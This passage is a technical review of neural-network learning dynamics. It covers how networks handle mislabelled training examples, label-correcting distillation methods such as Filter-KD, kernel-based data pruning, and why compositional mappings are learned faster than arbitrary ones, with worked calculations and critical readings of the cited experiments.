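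The two forces are easy to calculate here because the similarity of two examples is their dot product. Suppose $n = 1000$, $d = 900$, $\Delta = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.1$. A mislabelled example has a similarity to itself of about $1 + \sigma^2 d = 10$, so its own label pulls with a strength of about 10. The other 999 examples pull it towards its true class with an average strength of $1 - \Delta = 0.6$ each, or about 600 in total. Examples from the opposite cluster pull in the same direction because both their labels and their dot products have the opposite sign. Larger noise increases the example's similarity to itself, which is one reason the theorem requires a small $\sigma$.

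Liu and colleagues proved their result only for randomly wrong labels and a model in which the similarities between examples never change, and the part about early training describes the mislabelled examples only as a group. Ren's argument also covers deep networks, single examples and ambiguous inputs, but it is informal and gives no way to predict when a path will turn or how closely it will approach $p^*$.

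*On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) extends the two-stage result to a nonlinear model, a two-layer convolutional network. It is trained on artificial examples, each containing a signal that depends on the label and noise that does not. In the first stage, the network fits all the correctly labelled examples but not the mislabelled ones. In the second, the gradient along the noise becomes larger than the gradient along the signal, and the network memorizes the false labels.

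### When the neighbours point the wrong way

The update formula does not contain $p^*$. The neighbours pull the prediction towards the average of their own training labels, which leads to the truth only if that average is close to $p^*$. In Ren's synthetic data it is close by construction, because the procedure that generates an example also determines how likely each label is at that point. In other data, whether the average is close to $p^*$ depends on how the labels went wrong.

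Random label errors do surprisingly little harm early in training. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) reports an experiment in which multilayer perceptrons were trained with 20% to 80% of their labels corrupted, repeated over ten random seeds. After five epochs, the networks predicted the original label for 96% of the corrupted examples at the lowest noise level and 83% at the highest, and had memorized at most 3% of the false labels. After 200 epochs, they had memorized 96–98% of the false labels. The main runs used the Adam optimizer, so the pattern is not limited to the plain gradient descent used in the derivation.

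The networks could recover the truth even when four labels in five were false. If there are ten classes and the errors are spread evenly, the true class keeps 20% of the labels while each wrong class gets less than 9%. The true class therefore still has the largest share of the neighbours' average label, though by a smaller margin than before.

Human errors are less evenly spread, since people tend to confuse things that look alike. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) examined such errors in CIFAR-10N-Worst, a set of small photographs labelled by human annotators. Early in training, confidence in the true class rose fastest even on mislabelled photographs, and confidence in the given label overtook it only later. The paper's explanation is that correct labels dominate the gradient early on if most labels are correct. Most labels are correct in the dataset as a whole,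 but this may not hold in some regions of similar images.

Suppose annotators often mistake one breed of cat for a dog, so that six of the nine neighbours in the worked example also have the label "dog". At the start, the pull towards "dog" is $0.67 + 6 \times 0.3 \times 2/3 = 1.87$, while the pull towards "cat" is 0.6, so the prediction goes straight to "dog". A systematic labelling error can therefore produce the same kind of path as an easy example, and we could not detect it from any early checkpoint.

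*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) gives some direct evidence that wrong labels spread errors to other images. In an experiment with flipped MNIST labels, the ten training images that contributed most to one test error all had flipped labels. The result was much weaker on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, where 20% of training labels were flipped and three of the ten most harmful images had flipped labels. The paper calls this result significant, but ten images chosen at random would include at least three with flipped labels about a third of the time.

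A correctly labelled example from a rare subgroup can also take a zig-zag path if similar examples from another class outweigh those from its own. A correctly labelled hairless cat, for instance, might have similarity 0.3 to two other cats and 0.2 to nine dogs. At the start, the cats, including the image itself, pull the prediction towards "cat" with strength $1.6 \times 2/3 = 1.07$, and the dogs pull it towards "dog" with strength $1.8 \times 2/3 = 1.2$. The prediction therefore moves towards "dog" first and turns towards "cat" later. From the shape of the path alone, we could not tell this image from a dog mislabelled as "cat".

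A mislabelled example in a rare subgroup may also have too few neighbours to pull its prediction towards the truth. In the original cat example, three neighbours would pull with a strength of only 0.6, less than the false label's 0.67.

Rare and mislabelled examples behave differently on average. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) used similar reasoning before Ren's paper. It tracks the margin, which is the score for the given label minus the highest score for any other class. The margin should be very negative when updates from similar examples oppose the label. To find a cutoff, the method adds examples with deliberately false labels to the training data. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compared hard but correctly labelled images of skin lesions with mislabelled ones. Predictions for the hard images showed mixed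 behaviour, whereas those for the mislabelled images mostly kept disagreeing with the given label. These differences help in cleaning a dataset, but a method that works on average may still discard correctly labelled examples from a small subgroup.

### A task where false labels come first

The premise about neighbours fails more completely in modular arithmetic. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on sums such as $a + b$ modulo 113, where the result wraps around to 0 at 113. They used half of all possible pairs for training and replaced some of the answers with random wrong ones. The networks fitted the wrong answers slightly sooner than the correct ones with each of the several optimizers tested.

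The AKG decomposition suggests a possible reason. The network receives $a$ and $b$ as separate one-hot codes, so pairs that share a number are similar inputs. But two pairs that share exactly one number have different true answers, so training on the similar pairs lowers the predicted probability of the correct answer to $a + b$. A false answer to $a + b$ is the true answer for two of the similar pairs in the full table, and if either is in the training set, training on it raises the probability of that false answer.

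This cannot explain why Liu and Lu also found the same order on MNIST, where similar images usually share a label. They suggest that when each step uses the whole dataset, a mislabelled example can receive a stronger training signal than a correctly labelled one. But batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because the theorem of Liu and colleagues also assumes steps on the whole dataset and gives the opposite order. The conditions that produce each order are still unclear.

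Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks had nevertheless learned the rule. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the filtered networks were almost perfectly accurate on new sums, even when 80% of the training answers were false. A learning path would not have revealed this, because it records only a network's predictions.

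## Does the zig-zag path appear on real data, and is it useful?

Ren and colleagues looked for the zig-zag path in real photographs by training a ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and recording its predictions after every batch. Predictions over ten classes can't be plotted in a triangle, so they kept the probabilities of the correct class and the second-highest class and added up the rest as a third value.

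### A path hidden in noise

An easy image went quickly to its corner. For a hard image, the points lay almost everywhere in the triangle, in no visible order. Ren and colleagues put this down to the more complex network and data, and to the high learning rate early in training. They then smoothed the path with an exponential moving average (EMA):

$$\tilde q^{\,t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde q^{\,t} + \alpha\, q^t$$

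A small $\alpha$ gives each new prediction little weight, so brief jumps mostly cancel out. The smoothed path first moved towards the true class, then turned towards the given label. Ren shows similar smoothed paths for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and for an LSTM, an older type of language network, on news articles.

However, smoothing can mislead. An EMA of pure noise changes slowly, so it still traces a curve with bends. It can also pass through predictions the network never made. If the predictions for an image jump between near-certain "cat" and near-certain "dog", their average lies halfway, as if the network had sensibly judged the image ambiguous. The choice of images adds to the problem because, without $p^*$, Ren and colleagues picked hard images by their zig-zag score, which is high precisely when some other class receives a lot of probability.

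On the other hand, an average can't favour a class that the raw predictions never favoured, and noise wouldn't move the predictions for a mislabelled image towards its true class more than towards any other. Ren and colleagues also plotted randomly chosen images from a training set with some false labels. Easy images with correct labels still converged fast, and the mislabelled ones zig-zagged.

They ran two further checks. The first used CIFAR10H, which records how a group of people labelled each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and so approximates $p^*$. They trained a network on these images with ordinary one-hot labels and measured how far its predictions were from the distributions of human labels. Before overfitting set in, the smoothed predictions were closer than the raw ones, but only slightly on average. The difference was larger for the most difficult images.

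The second check uses no smoothing, and the turn still appears in the network's own predictions. Ren and colleagues changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images to a wrong class, then counted how often the network's top prediction was the original class. Before training, it was the original class for about 10% of the relabeled images, by chance. That share had risen to about 70% at the point where early stopping would end training, but it fell to zero by epoch 400 because the network had memorized every false label.

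The smoothed predictions recovered over 80% of the true labels. Some of this recovery may come from delay, since an EMA still includes predictions from before the turn. Only 2% of the labels were false, and the errors were random, which makes them much easier to correct than the systematic errors that people make. The count also uses only the top class, so it shows that most paths reach the true class, but not that they come close to $p^*$.

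### Are labels closer to the truth better labels?

If a network corrects labels for a while, it could supply the corrected labels to another network. In knowledge distillation, a teacher network trains first, and a student network then learns from the teacher's predicted probabilities. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed this in 2015 as a way to compress large networks into small ones. Researchers later found that a student could outperform its teacher in self-distillation, where both have the same architecture and training data. This is puzzling because the teacher has no information that the student lacks.

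Ren and colleagues explain it by the quality of the labels. They hypothesize that a student tends to generalize better when its training targets $p_{\text{tar}}$ are closer on average to $p^*$. A teacher can give an ambiguous 4 a target that splits the probability between "4" and "9". Label smoothing, an older remedy, mixes a little of the uniform distribution into every one-hot label, but it treats clear and ambiguous images alike.

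The hypothesis draws on a bound by Aditya Menon and colleagues. Let $R$ be a classifier's expected loss on new data and $R_{\text{tar}}$ its average loss on $N$ training examples with the chosen targets. If there are $V$ classes and no loss exceeds $\ell$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R_{\text{tar}} - R)^2\big] \le \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[p_{\text{tar}}^\top L\big] + \ell^2 V \big(\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p_{\text{tar}} - p^* \rVert_2\big)^2$$

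where the vector $L$ lists the loss for each possible label. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, so with enough data the distance between targets and truth dominates the bound.

This falls well short of a proof. The bound applies to a classifier chosen independently of the training examples, and it is loose. With ten classes, losses of at most 5 and an average distance of 0.1, the second term is 2.5, which allows a typical error of about 1.6. The bound also exaggerates the harm done by one-hot labels drawn at random from $p^*$. Their errors cancel over many examples, and $R_{\text{tar}}$ is already an unbiased estimate of $R$, so soft targets can help only by making the estimate less noisy.

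The synthetic data provided a more direct test. Ren and colleagues added different amounts of noise to $p^*$ and trained small networks on the resulting targets, repeating this 200 times. Test accuracy fell as the targets got farther from $p^*$, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.930. Calibration also got worse. A well-calibrated network is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, for example, and the expected calibration error measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy. This error rose with the targets' distance from $p^*$, with a correlation of 0.895. Because the experimenters set the noise themselves, the test shows that worse targets cause worse students. But the noise was random, whereas a trained teacher's errors follow patterns.

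Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, worked out how noise in the targets affects stochastic gradient descent. If the targets equal $p^*$ and the student can represent $p^*$, every example's gradient vanishes once the student reaches $p^*$, and training settles. One-hot labels keep producing nonzero gradients, because even a perfect prediction differs from the label. The proofs assume a well-behaved loss and a teacher whose probabilities have errors with mean zero and variance $\nu$. For each class, such a teacher adds less gradient noise than one-hot labels if $\nu$ is smaller than the class's true probability, and more if $\nu$ is larger.

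They tested this on CIFAR-100 with Bayesian teachers, which average the predictions of many random versions of their parameters and tend to be better calibrated. In all 12 pairings of teacher and student, the students of Bayesian teachers beat those of ordinary teachers, by up to 4.27 percentage points. In the pairing with the largest gain, the Bayesian teacher was only 0.26 points more accurate than the ordinary one. A second kind of Bayesian teacher was less accurate than the ordinary teacher in every pairing, yet its students did at least as well as the ordinary teacher's in 11 of the 12. The quality of a teacher's probabilities evidently matters as well as its accuracy, although nobody knows the true probabilities for these images.

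Other results fit the hypothesis less well. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) studied student models that learn from a teacher's feedback on each small step of their own attempts. Students trained only on attempts with noisy feedback improved about as fast as students trained on all attempts, so their progress may not come from matching the teacher. The best teacher also depends on the amount of data. *Grounding and Enhancing Informativeness and Utility in Dataset Distillation* (2026) used teachers to label small sets of synthetic images. A teacher from the tenth epoch gave better labels than a fully trained one when there was one image per class, but worse labels when there were 10 or 50.

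### Filter-KD

Early-stopped distillation takes its labels from a single checkpoint. For hard images this is a gamble, since their predictions jump about so much. Ren and colleagues therefore proposed Filter-KD, which trains the student on smoothed predictions:

1. Make a table with one row for each training image, and fill it with the untrained teacher's predictions.
2. Train the teacher on the given one-hot labels. Each time an image comes up, once per epoch, replace its row with 95% of the old row plus 5% of the current prediction (so $\alpha = 0.05$).
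3. Check the teacher against a validation set after every epoch, and stop early.
4. Train a new network, the student, with the rows of the table as its targets.

With $\alpha = 1$, the table holds only the latest predictions, so the method becomes early-stopped distillation. On CIFAR-100, the student reached at least 79.5% accuracy with any $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.2, compared with 78.4% with $\alpha = 1$.

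The main comparisons gave the following test accuracies, in per cent. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs with 200 classes.

| Training data | One-hot labels | Early-stopped distillation | Filter-KD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.34 | 95.42 | 95.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78.07 | 78.83 | 80.09 |
| TinyImageNet | 56.95 | 58.61 | 59.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 5% false labels | 53.02 | 53.53 | 56.43 |
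| TinyImageNet, 10% false labels | 52.02 | 52.99 | 55.51 |
| TinyImageNet, 20% false labels | 30.52 | 36.55 | 40.81 |

The gain on clean CIFAR-10 is small, but Filter-KD beat early-stopped distillation in each of five runs. It also cut the calibration error from 0.026 with one-hot labels to 0.007. On CIFAR-100, early-stopped distillation made the student more accurate than one-hot training but worse calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.067 against 0.053. This fits the hypothesis poorly, since accuracy and calibration improved together on the synthetic data.

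Filter-KD's largest gain over one-hot training, about ten points with 20% false labels, may be unreliable. One-hot accuracy falls by one point between 5% and 10% false labels and then by more than 21 points between 10% and 20%, so something besides the false labels may have gone wrong in the 20% runs. The gain of about three and a half points at 5% and 10% is probably a better guide.

Filter-KD needs some extra running time and a lot of memory. For a million images and a thousand classes, it would need a table of a billion numbers. Averaging the teacher's parameters instead would avoid the table, but when Ren and colleagues tried it, the averaged network was a worse teacher.

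At very high noise, the advantage over one-hot training disappears. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the labels of similar images becoming too unreliable to pull predictions towards the truth. This may not be the only reason, since the networks in the information-budget experiments recovered most original labels even with 80% corruption. The validation labels in Ren's experiments were also noisy, which could make it harder to stop training the teacher at the right time.

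They also warn that Filter-KD may help for other reasons, especially on clean data, and mention temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. They fixed it at 1 in the self-distillation comparisons above so that only the targets would differ between methods.

Studies of simpler models show more clearly when self-distillation can repair labels. *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analysed repeated rounds in which each student teaches the next. With plenty of data, three rounds nearly removed the effect of label noise. With little data, the first teacher was too inaccurate to correct the labels. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) cites earlier proofs that, with two classes and unlimited data, a student can tolerate more label noise than its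 teacher, but only while fewer than half the labels are wrong. Beyond that point, a second student's probabilities still move in the right direction, but not far enough to change its answers. Exaggerating the difference between the two models' predictions can correct those answers.

Some recent methods keep the smoothing but change what they average. *What Do Students Learn?* (2026) trains first on one-hot labels, because early predictions are unstable, and then adds soft labels from a moving average of how often the network confuses each pair of classes. It stores only one row of averages per class, but every image labelled "dog" then gets the same soft label, so the method can't single out a cat mislabelled as a dog. *Deep Probabilistic Supervision for Image Classification* (2025) argues that self-distillation methods generally stay anchored to the original hard labels, and proposes targets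 that can move away from them. In Filter-KD, the student never sees those labels, but its teacher trains on them, so the method relies on early stopping to limit the damage from wrong labels.

### Choosing which examples to train on

The influence between examples can also help to decide which ones to keep. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *lpNTK*, reduced the matrix $K$ for a pair of examples to one number that takes their labels into account:

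$$\text{lpNTK}(x_o, x_u) = \frac{1}{V}\; s(y_o)^\top K(x_o, x_u)\, s(y_u)$$

The vector $s(y)$ has $+1$ for the labelled class and $-1$ for every other class, matching the signs of the gap $G$. Guo and colleagues left out the gap's size because it shrinks as the network fits an example, so including it would make two well-learned examples seem unrelated. A positive value for a pair means the two examples are interchangeable, and a negative value means they are contradictory.

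This definition has a weakness that can be seen in a linear classifier. Two examples with the same label have a value of $x_o \cdot x_u$, as they should. If their labels differ, this value is multiplied by $(V-4)/V$, a factor of $-1/3$ for three classes but $+0.6$ for ten. With ten classes, two nearly identical digits with conflicting labels would therefore count as helping each other. This may partly explain why Guo and colleagues found that contradictory pairs were rare, although $K$ has a more complicated structure in deep networks. In one experiment, they replaced the signs with $1 - 1/V$ and $-1/V$, which makes the value negative for such a pair.

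The goal of that experiment was to predict forgetting, which happens when a network gets an example right at one check and wrong at the next. On CIFAR-10, the modified kernel predicted about 70% of these events, and about half of its predictions were correct.

The evidence for the zig-zag doesn't include an experiment that changes an example's neighbours directly, but Guo and colleagues ran one. They picked target images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and added other images to the training set. Over 100 random seeds, the network learned a target's label faster when the added images were interchangeable with it. They measured only the speed of learning, not the path of a mislabelled image, but the result supports the claim that training on an example's neighbours moves its prediction.

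To prune a dataset, they first removed redundant examples, those whose lpNTK value was higher with some other example than with themselves. CIFAR-10 accuracy barely changed, at 93.17% compared with 93.28% for the full set. When they ignored the labels in the calculation, accuracy fell to 90.93%. They then grouped the remaining examples by similarity and removed a tenth of the largest group at random. With about 20% of the data removed in total, accuracy was 93.55%, a small but statistically significant gain over the full set.

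The method requires a lot of computation because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of examples. It also needs a network already trained on the full dataset, so it cannot save the computation used in that first run. In *Uncovering Hidden Training Dynamics in Neural Networks via Inter-Sample Influence Graphs*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues estimate during training how a step on one example changes the loss on others. A summary of these influences correlated strongly with test accuracy when labels were noisy, so it could help judge a model before test results are available.

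Other papers use the kernel to choose data for different tasks. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) selects general text to add when a language model has little training data in a specialized field. *NTK-Guided Implicit Neural Teaching* (2025) trains a network to reproduce a signal, such as an image, and selects points that the network fits poorly and that strongly influence other points. In the AKG decomposition, these points have both a large gap and a large $K$.

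## Are compositional rules learned faster than arbitrary ones?

Ren first began to study training because his simulated agents learned compositional languages faster than arbitrary ones. The influence of one example on another may also explain this difference. In a four-page workshop paper, *Understanding Simplicity Bias towards Compositional Mappings via Learning Dynamics*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) looked for the same advantage in a task small enough to try every possible rule.

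### All 256 ways to name four objects

The task, Toy256, has four objects: a blue box, a blue circle, a red box and a red circle. A network has to give each one a code of two binary digits. There are four possible codes for each object, so there are $4^4 = 256$ possible mappings. Here are three of them:

| Object | Compositional | Holistic | Degenerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue box | 00 | 00 | 00 |
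| Blue circle | 01 | 01 | 00 |
| Red box | 10 | 11 | 00 |
| Red circle | 11 | 10 | 00 |

Eight of the 256 mappings are compositional, because either digit can stand for colour, with the other standing for shape, and 0 and 1 can go either way round in each digit. The 16 holistic mappings also give every object its own code but don't encode colour and shape separately. Four degenerate mappings give all the objects the same code. The remaining 228 give the same code to some of the objects but not all of them.

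The first digit of the holistic mapping above still encodes colour. The second is 0 for the blue box and the red circle and 1 for the other two, so knowing only the colour or only the shape does not help to predict it. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). All 16 holistic mappings have one XOR digit (sometimes with 0 and 1 swapped) and one digit for colour or shape. In Toy256, then, learning a holistic mapping instead of a compositional one means learning XOR in place of one of the two attributes.

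Ren and Sutherland trained a network with three hidden layers on each mapping separately, always from the same initial parameters. They measured learning speed by the area under the loss curve, which they call convergence time. The network learned the degenerate mappings fastest and compositional mappings faster than holistic ones.

To measure simplicity, they wrote each mapping as a small grammar that reuses rules where possible, then counted the bits needed to encode the grammar. Across the 256 mappings, this coding length correlated with convergence time at about 0.65. They repeated the experiment with different inputs, loss functions and optimizers. In all 12 settings with a plain multilayer network, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.69.

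The result was less consistent for a small ResNet trained on images. With stochastic gradient descent, the correlation was 0.67 for cross-entropy but not reliable for squared error. With Adam, it was negative for both losses (−0.51 and −0.29), so simpler mappings tended to take longer to learn. Ren suspects that architectures and optimizers have biases of their own, but the reversal remains unexplained.

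The correlations are also weaker evidence about compositionality than they seem. Only 24 of the 256 mappings give every object its own code, so most of the comparison is between mappings with different amounts of ambiguity. A second measure, topological similarity, is more closely related to compositionality. It is the correlation between the number of attributes in which two objects differ and the distance between their codes, and it equals 1 for every compositional mapping and −0.5 for every holistic one. In the 12 settings with a plain network, mappings with higher topological similarity tended to have shorter convergence times, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.80. For the ResNet, the strongest correlation was only −0.26.

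The networks trained on all four objects, so the experiment measures how fast they learned a rule, not whether they could apply it to a new object.

### Counting rules

Ren, Galkin and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Compositional Generalization using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings*, counted the possible mappings to show how much simpler the compositional ones are. Suppose that objects vary in $m$ factors, each with $v$ possible values, and that a code has $m$ positions with $v$ possible symbols. There are $v^m$ objects and just as many codes, so there are $(v^m)!$ one-to-one mappings, or bijections. To build a compositional one, we choose which position encodes which factor, in $m!$ ways, and then match symbols to values in each position, in $v!$ ways. This gives

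$$m!\,(v!)^m$$

compositional mappings. With three factors of four values, there are 64 objects and $6 \times 24^3 = 82{,}944$ compositional mappings. It takes about 16 bits to say which of these we mean, since $\log_2 82{,}944 \approx 16.3$. Naming an arbitrary bijection takes about 296 bits, because that is the logarithm of 64!. In Toy256 the difference is small, 3 bits against 4.6.

This count is based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object. No algorithm can compute it for every object, but any program that outputs the object gives an upper bound. A compositional mapping needs about 16 bits plus a fixed amount of code to decode them. Most bijections have no program much shorter than 296 bits, because there are far fewer short programs than bijections.

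A few arbitrary-looking mappings have short programs. For example, we can number the 64 objects and give each the code for the next number. This rule fits in one sentence, but it isn't compositional, because a carry from one digit sometimes changes the digit before it, as in ordinary addition. Compositional mappings are therefore only some of the simple mappings.

Ren and colleagues argue that this matters because the usual training signal doesn't favour compositional codes over holistic ones. Both identify every object equally precisely and carry the same information about the objects, so something else has to favour the compositional code. The counting argument alone can't explain why networks would learn compositional mappings faster, because gradient descent does not measure the length of programs.

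### How the objects help or hinder each other

Ren explains the difference in speed with the same analysis of forces he used for mislabelled images. When a network learns the code for the blue box, it also changes its predictions for the blue circle and the red box, which each share an attribute with it. If one digit always encodes colour, learning that digit for the blue box also helps with the blue circle. In a holistic mapping, some of these side effects push predictions in the wrong direction, and later updates have to undo them.

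Ren writes that all the updates align with the compositional mapping, which is a little too strong. Learning that the blue box maps to 00 also pushes the second digit of the blue circle towards 0, although it should be 1. Adding up the forces shows how much of the argument still holds.

Let an object have similarity $a$ to itself, $b$ to an object that shares one attribute with it, and $c$ to an object that shares neither. Write the target for a digit as $-1$ or $+1$, and suppose that all predictions start at zero. Each object then pushes the prediction for the blue box with a strength equal to its similarity, and it helps if the two have the same target. The total push towards the correct answer is

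$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{constant digit:}\quad & a + 2b + c\\
\text{colour or shape digit:}\quad & a + b - b - c = a - c\\
\text{XOR digit:}\quad & a - 2b + c
\end{aligned}
$$

For a colour digit, one neighbour helps learning and the other hinders it, so their effects cancel. Both neighbours hinder learning of an XOR digit, so the network learns the colour digit faster whenever $b > c$, that is, whenever sharing an attribute makes the network treat two objects as more similar.

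The other three objects receive the same push, so if the similarities stay fixed and the loss is squared error, each digit's gap shrinks at a rate proportional to this sum. The area under the digit's loss curve is inversely proportional to the sum. With $a = 1$, $b = 0.6$ and $c = 0.4$, the push is 2.6 for a constant digit, 0.6 for an attribute digit and 0.2 for an XOR digit. A compositional mapping has two attribute digits, so its area is $1/0.6 + 1/0.6 = 3.3$ in arbitrary units. A holistic mapping has one attribute digit and one XOR digit, so its area is $1/0.6 + 1/0.2 = 6.7$. The area for a degenerate mapping is about 0.8. Ren and Sutherland observed the same order, although similarities in their networks could change during training.

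The calculation also shows how much depends on the encoding of the inputs. Suppose the network received each object as two different facts, its colour and whether it is one of the pair "blue box or red circle". Two objects would then be similar if they shared the second fact, so the old XOR digit would be as easy to learn as colour, and shape would become the hard digit. People would still call shape the simpler attribute, but the network favours functions that give the same answer to inputs it treats as similar. Description length similarly depends on the choice of language, particularly for mappings as small as these.

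### The simplest answer ignores the input

If networks learn simple functions first, they should start by giving the same answer for every input, which is even simpler than following a compositional rule. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) found that they often do in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. The optimal constant solution is the best answer a learner can give without using the input. For squared error, it is the average of all the targets.

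Rubruck and colleagues used a task in which items belong to a hierarchy of categories. Early in training, the outputs of convolutional networks changed but stayed nearly the same across items. The average output came close to the optimal constant output, then moved away from it as the networks learned to tell the items apart. Human learners, who trained over three days, also relied early on how common each label was.

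For linear networks, the explanation involves bias terms, parameters that can shift a network's outputs by the same amount for every input. In the calculation above, a bias term adds the same amount to $a$, $b$ and $c$. The push for a constant digit grows by four times that amount, while the pushes for colour and XOR don't change. Rubruck and colleagues proved that deep linear networks with bias terms learn the constant answer first if the data have a suitable symmetry. When the inputs were uncorrelated, removing the bias terms eliminated this early phase. Correlated inputs could produce the phase even without bias terms, because all the inputs have something in common.

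This early phase would be hard to see for the bijections in Toy256. Each digit is 0 for two of the objects and 1 for the other two, so the best constant prediction is 50%, roughly where an untrained network starts. The early phase also means that a preference for simplicity does not by itself lead to a compositional code, because networks would learn a degenerate code even faster. In Toy256, they settle on a compositional code only when the training labels require it.

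### Simple, but not too simple

In most applications, nobody supplies labels for a network's internal code, so the network could solve its task with a holistic code. Ren and colleagues tried to prevent this with iterated learning, an idea from research on language evolution. Simon Kirby and other cognitive scientists proposed that languages become compositional as each generation learns them from the last. Learners favour languages that are easy to learn, while the need to communicate rules out languages in which everything has the same name.

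To apply this to a neural network, Ren and colleagues first made its internal code nearly discrete with a layer called a simplicial embedding. The layer splits the network's representation into $m$ groups of $v$ numbers and applies softmax to each group separately. At a low temperature, most of the probability in each group goes to one number, so the representation resembles a word of $m$ letters from an alphabet of $v$. Training then proceeds in generations:

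1. **Imitation.** A new student network learns to reproduce the teacher's code for each input. It trains on letters drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities.
2. **Interaction.** The student gets a new output layer and trains on the actual task.
3. **Succession.** The student becomes the teacher of the next generation.

In the imitation phase, the student trains on letters drawn at random from the teacher's predicted probabilities. If the teacher gives one letter a high probability, the student sees that letter in nearly every epoch and learns it quickly. If the probability is spread over several letters, the letter keeps changing and is hard to memorize. A letter that fits what the student has already learned about similar inputs still has an advantage, because training on those inputs also makes it more probable, much as training on similar images can correct for an image's false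 label. When Ren and colleagues used the teacher's most probable letters instead of random draws, performance dropped substantially.

One test of the method used 3dShapes, a set of artificial images in which the colours and the size of the object are known. A network had to predict a number calculated from these factors, for combinations that were missing from the training set. Neither iterated learning nor simplicial embeddings alone improved on ordinary training, but together they reduced the test error considerably. The combined method also raised the topological similarity between the network's code and the true factors well above the plateau reached with simplicial embeddings alone. A network first trained on the true factors did better still, which suggests that a code close to those factors helps with this task.

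The evidence is less clear for real molecules, where nobody knows the true factors. Ren and colleagues predicted molecular properties with two kinds of graph network, GCN and GIN. The table gives percentage scores for the first two datasets, where higher is better, and average error for the third, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Simplicial embeddings only | With iterated learning |
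|---|---|---|---|---|
| molhiv | GCN | 76.25 | 78.40 | 79.09 |
| molhiv | GIN | 76.99 | 78.21 | 78.61 |
| molpcba | GCN | 22.13 | 25.89 | 27.15 |
| molpcba | GIN | 22.64 | 25.66 | 28.02 |
| PCQM | GCN | 0.125 | 0.106 | 0.102 |
| PCQM | GIN | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.098 |

In four of the six comparisons, simplicial embeddings alone account for about three quarters or more of the gain. Iterated learning adds a further gain in every comparison, but some of these gains are within the variation between random seeds. It also takes a lot of compute, since every generation has to relearn much of what the previous one learned.

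A further test supports the idea that a demanding task makes the code more informative. Ren and colleagues froze the networks' codes and used them to predict whether a molecule contained certain structures, such as a benzene ring. Codes from networks trained on the 128 tasks in molpcba scored 0.931 on average, where guessing would score about 0.5. The average was almost the same (0.927) with only a tenth of the training molecules, but it fell to 0.867 with only one task.

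### Other accounts of the preference for simplicity

Ren's force analysis takes the network's architecture as given, while *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022) examines how the architecture affects what a network comes to share between inputs. It studies gated deep linear networks, in which gates switch linear pathways on or off depending on the input. The pathways race to reduce the same error, and those that serve many inputs learn faster because they receive more of the training signal, leaving little for the slower, more specialized pathways to learn. Sharing speeds up learning, as in Toy256, but here the inputs share pathways inside the network.

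The theories also differ in what they mean by compositional. In Toy256 we can check a code against known factors, but for most representations we don't know the factors. Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, therefore define the compositionality of a representation $Z$ without them:

$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}$$

Here $K(Z)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the representation, and $W$ is a set of "sentences", symbol sequences that describe each item. $K(Z \mid W)$ is the complexity that remains once we know the sentences. It includes the complexity of the function that turns sentences into representations and the bits needed to correct that function's errors. The sentences come from the shortest program for $Z$, so the experimenter cannot choose them to get a high score.

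The ratio is high if a representation is rich but becomes easy to describe once we know its parts. A constant representation has a ratio close to 1 because there is almost nothing for the sentences to describe. An arbitrary code also has a low ratio, because the function from sentences to representations is little more than a long list. The definition therefore captures both pressures in iterated learning and treats compositionality as a matter of degree. However, it describes a finished representation and does not predict how fast a network will learn it. Elmoznino and colleagues also acknowledge that calculating the ratio exactly is intractable, so anyone who uses it has to estimate it.

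Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, connect description length to the amount of training data. Imagine sending someone the labels of $N$ examples. We could first send a model and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

$$L(p) + N \cdot H(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the model's description and $H(p)$ is its average loss in bits per label. For example, a crude model might need 100 bits and lose 0.5 bits per label, while a better one needs 1,100 bits and loses 0.3. The better model is worth its extra 1,000 bits only above $1{,}000 / 0.2 = 5{,}000$ examples. With less data, the cruder model gives the shorter message.

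Marty and colleagues tested whether networks switch between features where this formula predicts. Their networks had to classify handwritten digits as small or large. A digit's colour was an easier but less reliable clue than its shape. Other experiments added a watermark, which was highly predictive but required the network to memorize many patterns. Networks relied on colour when they had little training data and on shape when they had more. In the watermark experiments, they relied on shape with intermediate amounts of data and on watermarks once they had enough examples to learn them. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

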